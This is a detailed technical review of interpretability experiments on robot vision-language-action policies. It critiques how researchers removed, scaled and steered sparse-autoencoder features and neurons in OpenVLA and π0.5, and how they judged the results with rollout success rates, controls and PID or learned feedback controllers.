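Wu and colleagues raise a different problem, which applies even without a hidden pathway. In one of the experiments they criticise, a patch makes a model give the answer from the run the patch was copied from. They point out that this fits the dummy explanation "return the answer of the other run", and that the direction came from a single pair of facts and was not tested on any others. The robot study does better on testing, because its features still work when the objects change places and the instruction grows longer. The longer instruction is a weaker test than it sounds, though, because in a model that processes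 text from left to right, the words after "banana" can't affect the activation at "banana". Adding them only tests what the later layers do with the edit.

The robot study has the same weakness on the first count. The copied values come from a run in which the apple was the object to pick up, so they could represent "apple" or "the object to pick up is the apple", and both interpretations predict the same reach. One way to distinguish them would be to copy values from an instruction such as "put the cup next to the apple" into "pick up the banana". If the robot still reached for the apple, the features would represent the object whatever its role in the sentence.

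## Removing features from a running robot policy: offline scores, rollout success and controls

The redirection study had no random control and no success rate for the unedited policy. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report both, along with several stricter controls, in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They mostly tested removal, switching off one SAE feature while a simulated robot worked and counting how often the robot still completed its task.

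The experiments use two vision-language-action models (VLAs). OpenVLA is a language model with 7 billion parameters that outputs each movement as a short string of tokens. In π0.5, a vision-language backbone called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal state to generate a stretch of continuous motion. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Without edits, OpenVLA succeeds in 68.0 percent of episodes and π0.5 in about 96 to 97 percent.

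### A good reconstruction can still stop the robot

Before editing any feature, Jin and colleagues tested whether the policies still worked when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation at one layer. They changed nothing else and ran whole episodes. The table compares the results with the usual offline score, the share of variance explained.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, unedited | Success on reconstructions |
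|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The policy had no successful rollouts with the SAE that had the best offline score, while two SAEs with worse scores did not reduce success. In π0.5, success stayed above 95 percent at all eight layers tested.

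Variance explained can mislead because it weights each direction by how much it varies, regardless of how much the policy relies on it. Suppose an activation has two numbers with variances of 999 and 1, and the robot's movement depends only on the second. An SAE that reproduces the first number and replaces the second with its average explains 99.9 percent of the variance but loses all the information that determines the movement. A similar loss may be happening in OpenVLA, where only about 3 percent of layer 16's 32,768 features are ever active, but the study doesn't test this.

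Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to the way it outputs movements. Each movement consists of seven tokens, and for each token the model picks one of 256 bins, each of which stands for a value. If bin 140 has a score of 5.1 and bin 128 a score of 5.0, a reconstruction error that shifts the scores by 0.2 can change the choice, and the robot then moves by a clearly different amount. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one wrong bin can disturb the rest of the movement, which in turn changes the next camera image. Failed episodes typically end in a stall, in which the policy outputs a movement close to zero, the arm stays where it is, the next image looks the same, and the policy makes the same choice again. An offline test would miss this because the stored images keep changing whatever the policy outputs. π0.5 has no bins, so a small error in the activation usually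 means a slightly different motion, which the policy can correct at the next image.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. With SAEs in place, the original OpenVLA also had 0 percent success at every layer but the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone but outputs continuous numbers, succeeded in 80.1 percent of episodes with SAEs, averaged over its 32 layers, and 95.4 percent without them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bins, however, because OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight movements in a single pass instead of working token by token. Either change could stop errors from compounding.

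The result of such a test depends on the SAE as well as the policy. In the same action expert of π0.5 where Jin and colleagues saw almost no loss, average success fell from 89.9 to 81.3 percent with the SAEs of Grant, Zhao and Wang. Success depends heavily on the number of active features per token. At layer 11, on one LIBERO suite, the robot succeeded in 8 of 30 episodes with 32 active features and in 28 of 30 with 128.

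Jin and colleagues add the reconstruction error back when they edit features, as Templeton and colleagues did, so the failures in the table don't affect the removal results. In OpenVLA they edit only layer 31. The 34.8 percent there still indicates that the dictionary misses something the policy needs, and editing its features can't reveal what that is. Results from a simple classifier also suggest that the dictionary loses information. On one suite, the classifier predicted whether an episode would succeed with 97.6 percent accuracy (balanced between successes and failures) from the average raw activation, but with only 79.4 percent from the average feature values.

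### One code per token, or one for the whole motion

The action expert of π0.5 works on 50 action tokens at once, one for each time step of the coming motion. An SAE can encode each token separately. Alternatively, it can encode the average of the 50 activations and write the same reconstruction back to every position. Grant, Zhao and Wang ran both versions in rollouts on five policies:

| Policy | Unedited | SAE per token | SAE on the average |
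|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action transformer) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

For π0.5, the SAEs trained on averages explained more than 95 percent of the variance offline. But averaging removes the distinction between activations from the start of the motion and those from its end, and a robot that can't tell approaching from releasing will fail. Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT keep such differences in their action tokens, while in the other three policies the tokens are nearly interchangeable. This explains why averaging does little harm in those three, but not why X-VLA loses 45 points with the per-token SAE.

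A third kind of SAE encodes each token, but its training rewards similar codes for neighbouring time steps. It explained at least 97 percent of the variance in π0.5, yet success fell to 71.5 percent. It also did worse than the ordinary per-token SAE on the other four policies.

All of these figures come from replacing the activation. When the researchers instead added only the SAE's edit to the original activation, the success rate with the averaging SAEs rose from 0.0 to 73.3 percent on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0 to 82.0 percent on GR00T and from 3.3 to 100 percent on X-VLA, each in a single matched setting. They have no such result for π0.5. Much of the collapse therefore seems to come from overwriting the differences between tokens. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem because they encode every token separately and edit the activation without replacing it.

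### Finding candidates through events

A rollout takes too long for researchers to test every feature, so they need a shortlist. Jin and colleagues build theirs from what the robot does, without using the SAE. They find the smallest set of points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the whole path. Each episode has about four to seven of these points, which tend to mark moments such as a grasp or a release. They then group similar moments from the same task by camera image, robot state and progress through the episode. They keep the groups that occur in at least half of the task's episodes and call them events.

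The event-aligned ranking scores features by how sharply their activation changes around events. It compares a feature's values in the five steps before and after a key moment with three shapes (a brief pulse, a step up and a step down), after subtracting the average of each shape. In a shortened window of three steps, the step-up shape becomes roughly $(-0.82,\ 0.41,\ 0.41)$. A feature with the values $(0, 2, 2)$ scores

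$$-0.82 \times 0 + 0.41 \times 2 + 0.41 \times 2 \approx 1.6,$$

whereas a feature that stays at $(10, 10, 10)$ scores zero, however active it is.

The event-aligned ranking has three others for comparison. The window-mean ranking uses a feature's average value around events, so it would rank the constant feature higher. The task-mean ranking uses the average over all time steps. The random ranking draws from features that are active in at least one episode and that the other rankings did not pick. The window-mean and task-mean rankings select nearly the same features. The event-aligned ranking shares only 5 percent of its choices with them in OpenVLA and about half in π0.5.

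### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues took the top five features from each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5. In each run, they set one of these features to zero for the whole episode. The table gives average success rates for some of the layers.

| Policy and layer | Unedited | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
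| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, event-aligned features matter more than the others. Each average covers about 1,000 episodes, so chance variation between episodes can't explain a 20-point gap. However, the top three features account for nearly all of the damage.

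The random features are a weaker control than they appear, because removing them may change the activation much less than removing the event-aligned features does. Removing a rarely active feature changes almost nothing, and the random group could include a feature that fired once in hundreds of episodes. For OpenVLA, the task-mean features are a better comparison because they have the highest average values in the dictionary. Removing them probably shifts the activation at least as far as removing the event-aligned features, yet it lowers success by only 4.5 points. This is decent evidence that the damage in OpenVLA depends on which features are removed, not just on the size of the edit.

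This argument doesn't work for the action expert, where removing almost any scored feature brings success close to zero and removing either of the two exceptions still lowers it by more than 70 points. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the action expert is sensitive to many features, and don't claim that the features belong to particular events. Grant, Zhao and Wang found the same fragility when they instead selected features by their association with concepts such as "bowl" or "open". At most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40 percent of their removals cut success by 50 points or more. In OpenVLA-OFT, 92 percent of removals had no effect. The selection method also matters. On one suite, removing a π0.5 feature chosen for its link to a concept left success at 93 percent, while removing one chosen because it tracked the arm's movements lowered success by 14 points.

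Removing a single feature from the backbone of π0.5 has little effect, but this doesn't mean that the backbone has little control over the robot. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features together at layer 0, success on one suite fell from 97.8 to 8.0 percent. The same removal at layer 16 had no measurable effect. The action expert takes input from the backbone at every layer, so a late edit can change only the input from the last layers.

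Adding a direction to the backbone is more informative than removing features. When Grant, Zhao and Wang replaced the instruction with filler words, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then added a single direction at layer 2 of the backbone, the average difference between activations under the real instruction and under the filler, and the policy completed the task in 113 of 150 episodes. A random direction of the same length gave 6 successes, and the direction for a different task gave 2. At layer 5, a direction built from 32 SAE features did nearly as well as the original direction, with 64 successes against 74. As with the redirected fruit, random disruption is unlikely to produce this result, so the recovery is much stronger evidence of a specific effect than a fall in the success rate. However, the direction comes from runs of the same task in the same scene,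 so adding it restores a known goal and doesn't test whether the direction would work elsewhere.

The same experiment complicates the advice on averaging, because on X-VLA the averaging SAE preserved the robot's movements better but destroyed the signal for the goal. With a per-token SAE in the language pathway, adding the instruction signal led to 54 successes in 90 episodes, compared with 2 with an averaging SAE.

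### Pushing equally far in other directions

To separate the SAE feature from the size of the edit, Jin and colleagues ran a further experiment with milder steering. They scaled the top event-aligned feature to 60 percent of its value instead of removing it. If the feature's value is 10 and its decoder direction has length one, this moves the activation by a distance of 4. They measured this distance $\delta$ at every step and, in separate runs, moved the activation equally far along some other direction $v$ of length one:

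$$x' = x - \delta\, v .$$

The controls change the activation only when the SAE feature is active, because $\delta$ is zero otherwise. The other directions were a single coordinate of the activation, one of the 64 directions along which activations vary most (from principal component analysis, PCA), one from independent component analysis (ICA), a random direction, and the difference between average activations inside and outside events. For all but the last, the researchers used the event-aligned ranking to pick one direction from many candidates, so even the random direction is the highest-ranked of 64 candidates. Each figure is the success rate over 20 tasks, with ten episodes per task.

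| Edit | π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | OpenVLA, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 72.0% |
| SAE feature | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| PCA direction | 79.5% | 73.0% |
| Single coordinate | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| ICA direction | 84.0% | 73.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% | 70.5% |
| Difference in means | 90.5% | 72.5% |

In the action expert, scaling down the SAE feature causes a 22-point drop, and a random push of the same size causes a 10-point drop. Nearly half of the damage therefore comes with any push of this size. The other 12 points are evidence that the feature has a specific effect. This evidence is more convincing because scaling a feature down only weakens something already in the activation, while the control pushes can move the activation outside its natural range. We would expect the controls to do more damage for that reason, but the SAE feature still does the most.

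The SAE feature's lead over the PCA direction is only 2.5 points, and their 95 percent intervals overlap (74.0 to 80.0 percent for the SAE feature, 78.5 to 80.0 percent for PCA). The PCA interval also looks too narrow. For 159 successes in 200 independent trials, the Wilson formula gives about 73 to 85 percent. The reported interval makes sense if the researchers resampled episodes within each task, as they did in another test, and if outcomes were almost all-or-nothing by task. The push would produce exactly this interval if it made every episode fail in four tasks, left fifteen tasks unaffected and caused a single failure in the remaining one. In that case, the effective sample is 20 tasks rather than 200 episodes. The 12-point lead over the random direction then amounts to about two and a half tasks, and the lead over PCA to half a task.

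So the feature's effect is probably specific compared with that of a random push, but the experiment gives little reason to think that an SAE finds more damaging directions than PCA. PCA is also far simpler and needs no dictionary training.

This experiment settles very little for OpenVLA, because none of the edits moved the success rate outside the interval for the unedited policy, so there was no effect to compare. The 19-point drop came from removing features entirely, an edit two and a half times as large. The same comparison with features removed entirely is missing, but other researchers could run it because the SAEs for layer 31 are public as *event-sae-openvla-libero*.

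### Other tasks and shorter edits

To test whether the effects are selective, Jin and colleagues sampled 30 events per policy from LIBERO-10, the suite with the most varied tasks. They took the top feature for each event and suppressed it both on the task the event came from and on a different task. (The latest version of the paper corrects an error in how the original OpenVLA test matched features to tasks. The conclusion stayed the same.)

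| Policy and edit | Drop on the target task | Drop on another task | Difference in success-rate change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31, feature removed | 17.8 points | 17.3 points | −0.4 (−6.9 to 6.0) |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11, feature scaled to 70% | 24.0 points | 26.9 points | +2.9 (−1.6 to 7.3) |

The features are evidently not specific to a task, and the intervals allow only a small advantage either way. But they could still be selective for one part of a task, such as grasping. A feature for closing the gripper ought to matter in every task that involves grasping, and this test would count it as unselective. To find out, researchers would have to check whether removing a "grasp" feature disrupts the grasp but not the reach before it, which the success rate of a whole episode can't show.

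The length of the edit turns out to matter as much as the choice of feature. For 12 tasks, Jin and colleagues took starting positions from which the unedited π0.5 had succeeded, and removed one event-aligned feature at layer 17 of the action expert for different periods:

| Feature removed | When | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Last 10 steps before the usual completion | 83.9% |
| Selected | Last 30 steps before the usual completion | 71.1% |
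| Selected | 30 earlier steps, when the feature is most active | 58.3% |
| Selected | Whole episode | 16.7% |
| Random | Last 30 steps before the usual completion | 91.7% |

When the feature was removed for the whole episode, ten tasks failed every time and two succeeded every time. Jin and colleagues suggest that the effects of a persistent edit accumulate and drive the robot into situations it rarely meets otherwise. Whole-episode removal therefore measures both what the feature does at its event and how well the policy performs under a constant disturbance. The near-zero rates in the action expert shouldn't be taken as a measure of how important a feature is at any one moment.

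The two features can be compared directly only in the last 30 steps, where removing the selected feature leaves success 20 points lower than removing the random one. Most of the losses from removing the random feature came from one task, where success fell to 26.7 percent. Success on the other eleven tasks averaged 97.6 percent. But the random feature was again not matched in size to the selected one, and it was never removed for the whole episode or in the earlier window, where removing the selected feature did the most harm.

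### The damage is reproducible but the features aren't

If an SAE feature corresponds to a variable that the policy uses, it would ideally reappear when the SAE is retrained. Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs for OpenVLA's layer 31 and three for the action expert's layer 17, using the same activations within each layer but different random starting weights. Offline scores and the policy's success rate when run on reconstructed activations barely changed. But when they matched features by decoder direction, only zero to two of the top five event-aligned features reappeared from one SAE to the next.

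In the action expert, the effect of removal did carry over. On new starting positions, removing the top three features of each SAE in turn lowered success by 67 to 89 points on average. This supports the claim that removing a top-ranked feature changes the score, but a network that breaks when it loses any of many strong components would show the same drop. Labels for individual features are less well supported, because another SAE may divide the same activations differently.

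Resampling the episodes with the SAE fixed was less of a problem. The top features in OpenVLA and the backbone mostly stayed the same, and the action expert typically kept two of its top three.

### Lifting the bowl higher

A fall in the success rate shows only that something went wrong, so Jin and colleagues also amplified features and measured a continuous quantity, how high the robot lifts an object. In their main experiment, at layer 5 of the action expert, they tested three ranked and three random features on each of two tasks with a bowl. Amplifying one ranked feature to 1.5 times its normal value made the robot lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher than usual, and it succeeded in all 20 episodes. On the other task, the feature that stood out was a random one. Amplifying it made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it succeeded in all 30 episodes.

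These results show that an edit can change how the robot performs a task without making it fail. A random draw of features did about as well as the ranking, so the results don't establish that the ranking finds the right features. The researchers picked the two features after seeing the results, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

A later experiment is better controlled. It uses different SAEs, two features chosen by event-aligned ranking, and 30 new starting positions per task. For feature 21, on the task of putting the bowl on the stove, the results were:

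| Scale | Change in maximum lift (95% interval) | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | −14.08 cm (−14.46 to −13.68) | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.46 cm (−0.94 to 0.04) | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unedited) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.945 cm (0.43 to 1.46) | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.59 cm (0.09 to 1.11) | 30 of 30 |

Multiplying the feature by 1.5 raised the bowl by only a centimetre, and doubling it added less than that. Setting it to zero lowered the bowl by 14 cm, but the robot failed every time, so the drop isn't evidence about whether the feature controls height.

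Amplifying feature 21 lifted the bowl 2.244 cm higher than amplifying a random feature by the same factor. Feature 21 itself raised the bowl by 0.945 cm, so the random feature must have lowered it by about 1.3 cm, which accounts for more than half of the gap. Another random feature had raised a bowl by 6.1 cm, so the result depends heavily on which random feature is drawn. A convincing control would use many random features and report where feature 21's effect falls in the distribution of theirs.

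Editing the second feature, number 628, increased the lift of a milk carton compared with no edit. The lift was 0.398 cm lower than with an edit to a random feature (interval −0.825 to 0.021 cm), so without this control the result would have looked like a second success.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether amplifying feature 21 could produce the lift when the instruction didn't call for it. They gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction that didn't involve handling any object. The unedited policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 episodes, presumably because the scene itself suggests the task. Amplifying feature 21 reduced the lift by 4.1 cm relative to no edit, a result indistinguishable from the average of ten matched random features. The researchers therefore don't claim that the feature can induce the motion. Scaling an inactive feature has no effect, but here it clearly reduced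 the lift, so inactivity can't fully explain the failure.

Judged by the four claims, feature 21 changes the score, and its effect is selective in the narrow sense that success, timeouts and arm stability did not change reliably. The test of whether the effect is specific to feature 21 used only one random feature as a control. A label such as "lift height" no longer describes the feature's effect when the instruction changes.

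### On physical robots

Jin and colleagues also tested SAE features on a real arm, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features at layer 17 of the action expert left the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction, and stronger suppression left it farther still. Results at earlier layers were noisier. These results show that the edit interferes with following the instruction. Sending the arm to the other colour on demand would be a much harder test, which the researchers leave to future work. They limited the strength of the edits for safety. In simulation, success falls from near normal to near zero over a narrow band of strengths, so a slightly excessive edit could make a real arm swing unpredictably.

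On the same robot, Jin and colleagues tried to steer with value vectors, which are directions taken from the policy's feed-forward layers and chosen by the words they are associated with. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, had used such directions to change properties like a robot's speed. Jin and colleagues selected six directions for red and six for yellow, told the robot only to approach the chips, and ran ten episodes per condition. The directions did not consistently move the arm toward the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The method failed to extend to colour in this test, but with so few episodes, a different policy and a different goal, this doesn't contradict the original results on speed.

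Grant, Zhao and Wang say they would have expected this failure because, in their account, changing the goal requires editing the part of the network that selects goals. But the failed directions came from the PaliGemma backbone, where they locate goal selection in π0.5. A better explanation may be that the feed-forward layers are the wrong place to look for directions that change the goal, if π0.5 is similar to SmolVLA. In their SmolVLA experiments, copying the full activations under the real instruction restored the goal in 44 of 50 episodes, but copying only the outputs of early feed-forward layers restored it in none.

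Their own experiment on a physical arm used whole activations instead of features. They recorded the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and copied them in, step by step, during another. The arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 episodes, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. Random vectors of equal length produced the recorded task in 1 of 48. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials. They infer that the action expert represents places, not objects.

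The trial with the moved object is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the arm was in effect playing back a recording and could hardly have followed the object. The robot's motion is computed from the last layer, and Grant, Zhao and Wang confirm in simulation that copying these two layers, with the same starting noise, reproduces the recorded movement exactly. Their tests without copied activations are more informative. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up in any of three suites, although one of those tests was small.

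In training, each object tends to appear in the same few places, so a feature that seems to represent the bowl could equally represent the spot where the bowl usually stands. Jin and colleagues have an AI model describe their events, but they leave the meaning of individual features open. To support a label such as "reaching for the bowl", they would have to move the bowl, as the redirection study did with its mirrored scenes.

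## Adjusting the steering strength during a robot's task

A fixed steering strength is hard to choose when a slightly larger one can stop the robot from completing its tasks, as with π0.5. The right strength can also change during a task. Steering that lifts the arm may be fine while the robot carries a cup, but not while it puts the cup into a microwave. Feedback steering could help with both problems.

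Babu and colleagues' method, CTRL-STEER, uses feedback to control the height and speed of a robot's arm. It steers neurons in OpenVLA's feed-forward layers, not SAE features, so its results aren't direct evidence about SAEs. They are still relevant because the study compares fixed and feedback steering on the same tasks, and the effect of adding feedback doesn't depend much on the source of the steering direction. Zhou and colleagues' method, SteerAct, applies feedback to a single SAE feature.

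### Choosing neurons by the words they promote

CTRL-STEER builds on the value-vector method from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, which needs no training data. A feed-forward layer computes one activation $f_i(x)$ per neuron from its input $x$, and then outputs the sum

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i .$$

The value vector $w_i$ is the same for every input. It lies in the same space as the model's final activation, so researchers can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For example, they label a neuron "fast" if its highest-scoring tokens are "fast", "quick" and "rapid". They then group neurons with similar top tokens into a cluster, by hand or with a nearest-neighbour search, and set $f_i(x)$ to a constant $\alpha$ for every neuron in the cluster. This is a form of clamping, with $w_i$ in place of the decoder direction.

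The neurons' labels come from words, but the policy outputs movements, so a "fast" neuron may not make the robot faster. In simulation, "fast" clusters moved OpenVLA's arm 27.73 percent farther on average than "slow" clusters did. The standardized effects ranged from −0.09, a slight effect in the wrong direction, to 1.42. On a physical arm with a different policy, π0-FAST, the "low" and "slow" clusters produced the lowest and slowest motion, but the "high" and "fast" clusters produced motion similar to that without steering. Random vectors also made little difference. The paper suggests that the policy may already treat its normal motion as high and fast.

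The speed result on the physical arm comes from an offline evaluation. At each step, the researchers computed a movement for every variant but executed only the unsteered one. The results therefore show what the policy predicted along an unsteered path, not whether a robot under "slow" steering would have completed the task. For height, however, they ran ten rollouts per variant.

The paper also warns that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector associated with "up" in one context may behave differently in another. (The attempt to extend the method to colours, described in the previous section, failed.) Babu and colleagues select ten neurons per concept from all of OpenVLA's feed-forward layers, partly by hand, so their method has the same problems.

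### From a measured error to a strength

With $c_t$ for the height or speed that CTRL-STEER measures at time step $t$, and $c^*$ for the target, the error is

$$e_t = c^* - c_t .$$

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the most common kind in industry, turns this error into a steering strength:

$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The proportional term responds to the current error, and the integral term responds to the error accumulated so far. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and can damp the motion before it overshoots. Babu and colleagues set the gains to $K_P = 4$, $K_I = 0.5$ and $K_D = 1$, with a control horizon of 20 steps.

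To see why the integral term matters, suppose the gripper starts at a height of 0.10 m, the target is 0.20 m, and each unit of strength raises the height at which the gripper settles by 0.01 m. We first use only the proportional term, with a gain of 100. The initial error of 0.10 m gives a strength of 10, which would be enough to reach the target if it lasted. But as the gripper rises, the error shrinks, and the strength shrinks with it. The gripper settles at the height $h$ that satisfies

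$$h = 0.10 + 0.01 \times 100\,(0.20 - h),$$

which is 0.15 m. There the error is 0.05 m and the strength is 5, just enough to keep the gripper where it is. (This assumes that the gripper moves gradually. If it jumped to its new height at every step, it would alternate between 0.10 and 0.20 m forever.)

A proportional controller produces no steering when the error is zero, so here the gripper always stops below the target. An added integral term keeps growing as long as the gripper is too low. The gripper can then come to rest only at the 0.20 m target, where the accumulated errors alone produce a steering strength of 10.

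A fixed strength of 10 would have reached the same height, so an experimenter who knew the effect of the direction in advance would not need the controller. But suppose that the direction has only half the expected effect:

| Effect of one unit of strength | Height with fixed strength 10 | Height with feedback | Strength that feedback settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 10 |
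| 0.005 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 20 |

### A controller can hide a weak direction

Under fixed steering, the weaker direction falls 5 cm short of the target. Under feedback, both directions reach the target and differ only in the steering strength used. A controller is meant to do this when the goal is to place the gripper at 0.20 m, but it makes the score less informative about whether the direction represents height.

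Feedback can hide an impure direction in the same way. Suppose each unit of strength also moves the gripper 2 mm sideways. The gripper is then off by 2 cm at a strength of 10 and by 4 cm at 20, but its height is correct in both cases. A successful feedback run therefore shows that steering along this direction can control the gripper's height, but not whether the feature affects anything else. The logged strengths and the side effects measured at those strengths are better evidence about the feature than the final height is.

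In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction formally, between observable and controllable features. By a "feature" they mean a measurable property of the robot's behaviour, such as its height. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function recovers its value from the activations for every input. It is controllable to a target range if a single rule for editing the activations brings its value into that range for every input. They describe observability and controllability as independent, so a feature that researchers can read from a layer's activations may still be hard to control there. Their definition of controllability doesn't limit the size of the edit or what else it changes.

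Their own controller uses a readout to decide how hard to push. A linear probe estimates the property as $\hat\xi = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the average activation over all tokens. If the estimate is below the lower limit $\xi_{\min}$, the controller adds to every token

$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2},$$

which is the smallest push that brings the estimate up to the limit. If the probe reads 0.12 m, the limit is 0.15 m and $\|w\|^2 = 4$, the push is $0.0075\,w$, and the new reading is $0.12 + 0.0075 \times 4 = 0.15$ m. A reading within the target range leads to no push.

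The new reading is correct by construction, but the arm may respond less than the probe predicts. The rule doesn't accumulate past errors, so an arm that responds too weakly could stay outside the range, like the gripper under proportional control. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore also test the arm's behaviour. They report that steering helped π0.5 stay within its limits, both in LIBERO and on a physical robot, that π0.5 still completed its tasks, and that steering added about 1 percent more computation.

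Feedback cannot hide every flaw in a steering direction. If the direction has no effect on height, the strength grows until it reaches a cap or the robot breaks down, and the error remains. If the direction lowers the gripper instead of raising it, each correction makes the error larger. So when a PID controller reaches its target in many different scenes, that is evidence that the direction has a dependable effect with the right sign. A very weak direction may need so much strength that the robot fails its task, which lowers the success rate.

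The log of strengths isn't conclusive either. A strength of 20 may mean that the direction is weak, that the target was far away, or that the vector was short. To compare two directions, researchers would need to use the same targets and scenes and measure strength as the distance the activation moves. Even then, a high strength indicates that a direction is weak, not that it is impure. Some clean directions are weak and some impure ones are strong, so researchers have to judge purity from the side effects. It would also help to run the same controller with a random direction of equal length. If the controller reached the target with similar strengths, the result would not show that the chosen direction represents height any better than the random one.

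### A second controller, trained on success

Babu and colleagues also train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a small policy tries out strengths and learns from rewards. Its input consists of the activations of the selected neurons, the latest change in these activations, the previous strengths and the fraction of the episode that has passed. Its output is a strength for each neuron. The reward at each step is

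$$r_t = r_{\text{steer}}(t) + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}},$$

where $r_{\text{steer}}$ is the current height or speed, $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards completing the task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They train a separate controller for each task and start it from the strengths that the PID controller produced.

The controller's reward includes the height, but its input doesn't. The trained controller never computes a distance from a target while it runs, so, like *Control Reinforcement Learning*, it is a borderline case of feedback steering.

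Babu and colleagues judge steering by height, speed and task success, which are also the quantities in the reward used to train the controller. Success may therefore rise because the controller has learned to help with the task through whatever ten neurons it was given. Training the same controller on ten random neurons would test this. The PID controller has a milder version of the problem, since it minimises the distance to a target height or speed but receives no signal about success.

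### The controllers preserve success but barely steer

Babu and colleagues ran 800 rollouts per method, 20 on each of LIBERO's 40 tasks. The table's averages give the four task suites equal weight.

| Steering | Success (height) | Mean height | Success (speed) | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.37% | 0.79 m | 71.37% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 70.75% | 0.79 m | 71.63% | 14.4 cm/s |
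| Fixed, strength 10 | 71.25% | 0.79 m | 57.88% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 27.37% | 0.76 m | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.00% | 0.79 m | 72.50% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 0.79 m | 76.12% | 14.2 cm/s |

Strong fixed steering ruins the robot's performance. Both controllers avoid this, but they leave the motion almost unchanged. The target speed was 30 cm/s, and the average error was about 16 cm/s both without steering and with either controller. The target height was twice the initial height, which the unsteered robot never exceeded, and the controllers didn't raise the average height.

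Averages may understate the effect, because the arm has to slow down and stay low to grasp something. Babu and colleagues therefore prefer two other measures. The first adds up how far and for how long the gripper stays above a threshold height, and the second measures how far the speed rises above 20 cm/s. These measures lead to much the same conclusion. The first averaged 96.2 without steering, 97.7 with PID and 96.1 with the learned controller. With a fixed strength of 10 it averaged 101.6, at nearly the same success rate as PID. The excess speed was about 3 cm/s without steering and with either controller.

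In LIBERO, the steering score wasn't good, so feedback didn't make a weak direction look effective. Either the neurons have little useful effect or the controllers set the steering strength too low. The log of strengths would help distinguish these explanations, but the results tables don't include the strengths.

The results on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, another robot dataset, are more favourable to feedback. Without steering, OpenVLA moved at an average of 16.9 cm/s and succeeded in 40 percent of trials. PID raised the speed to 18.9 cm/s and the success rate to 45.8 percent, and the learned controller raised them to 21.4 cm/s and 48.9 percent. A fixed strength of 20 raised the speed further, to 25.2 cm/s, but cut the success rate to 14.9 percent. This is the study's best evidence that feedback improves the trade-off between steering and success, but the comparison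 doesn't include a weaker fixed strength, which might have struck a similar balance.

A test on another policy, X-VLA, shows a weakness of the area measure. The learned controller increased the area above the threshold from 162 to 400 without reducing success, but the mean height fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.037 m, and the 95th percentile also fell. The area accumulates over time, so a robot that stays above the threshold longer can get a higher score without lifting anything higher.

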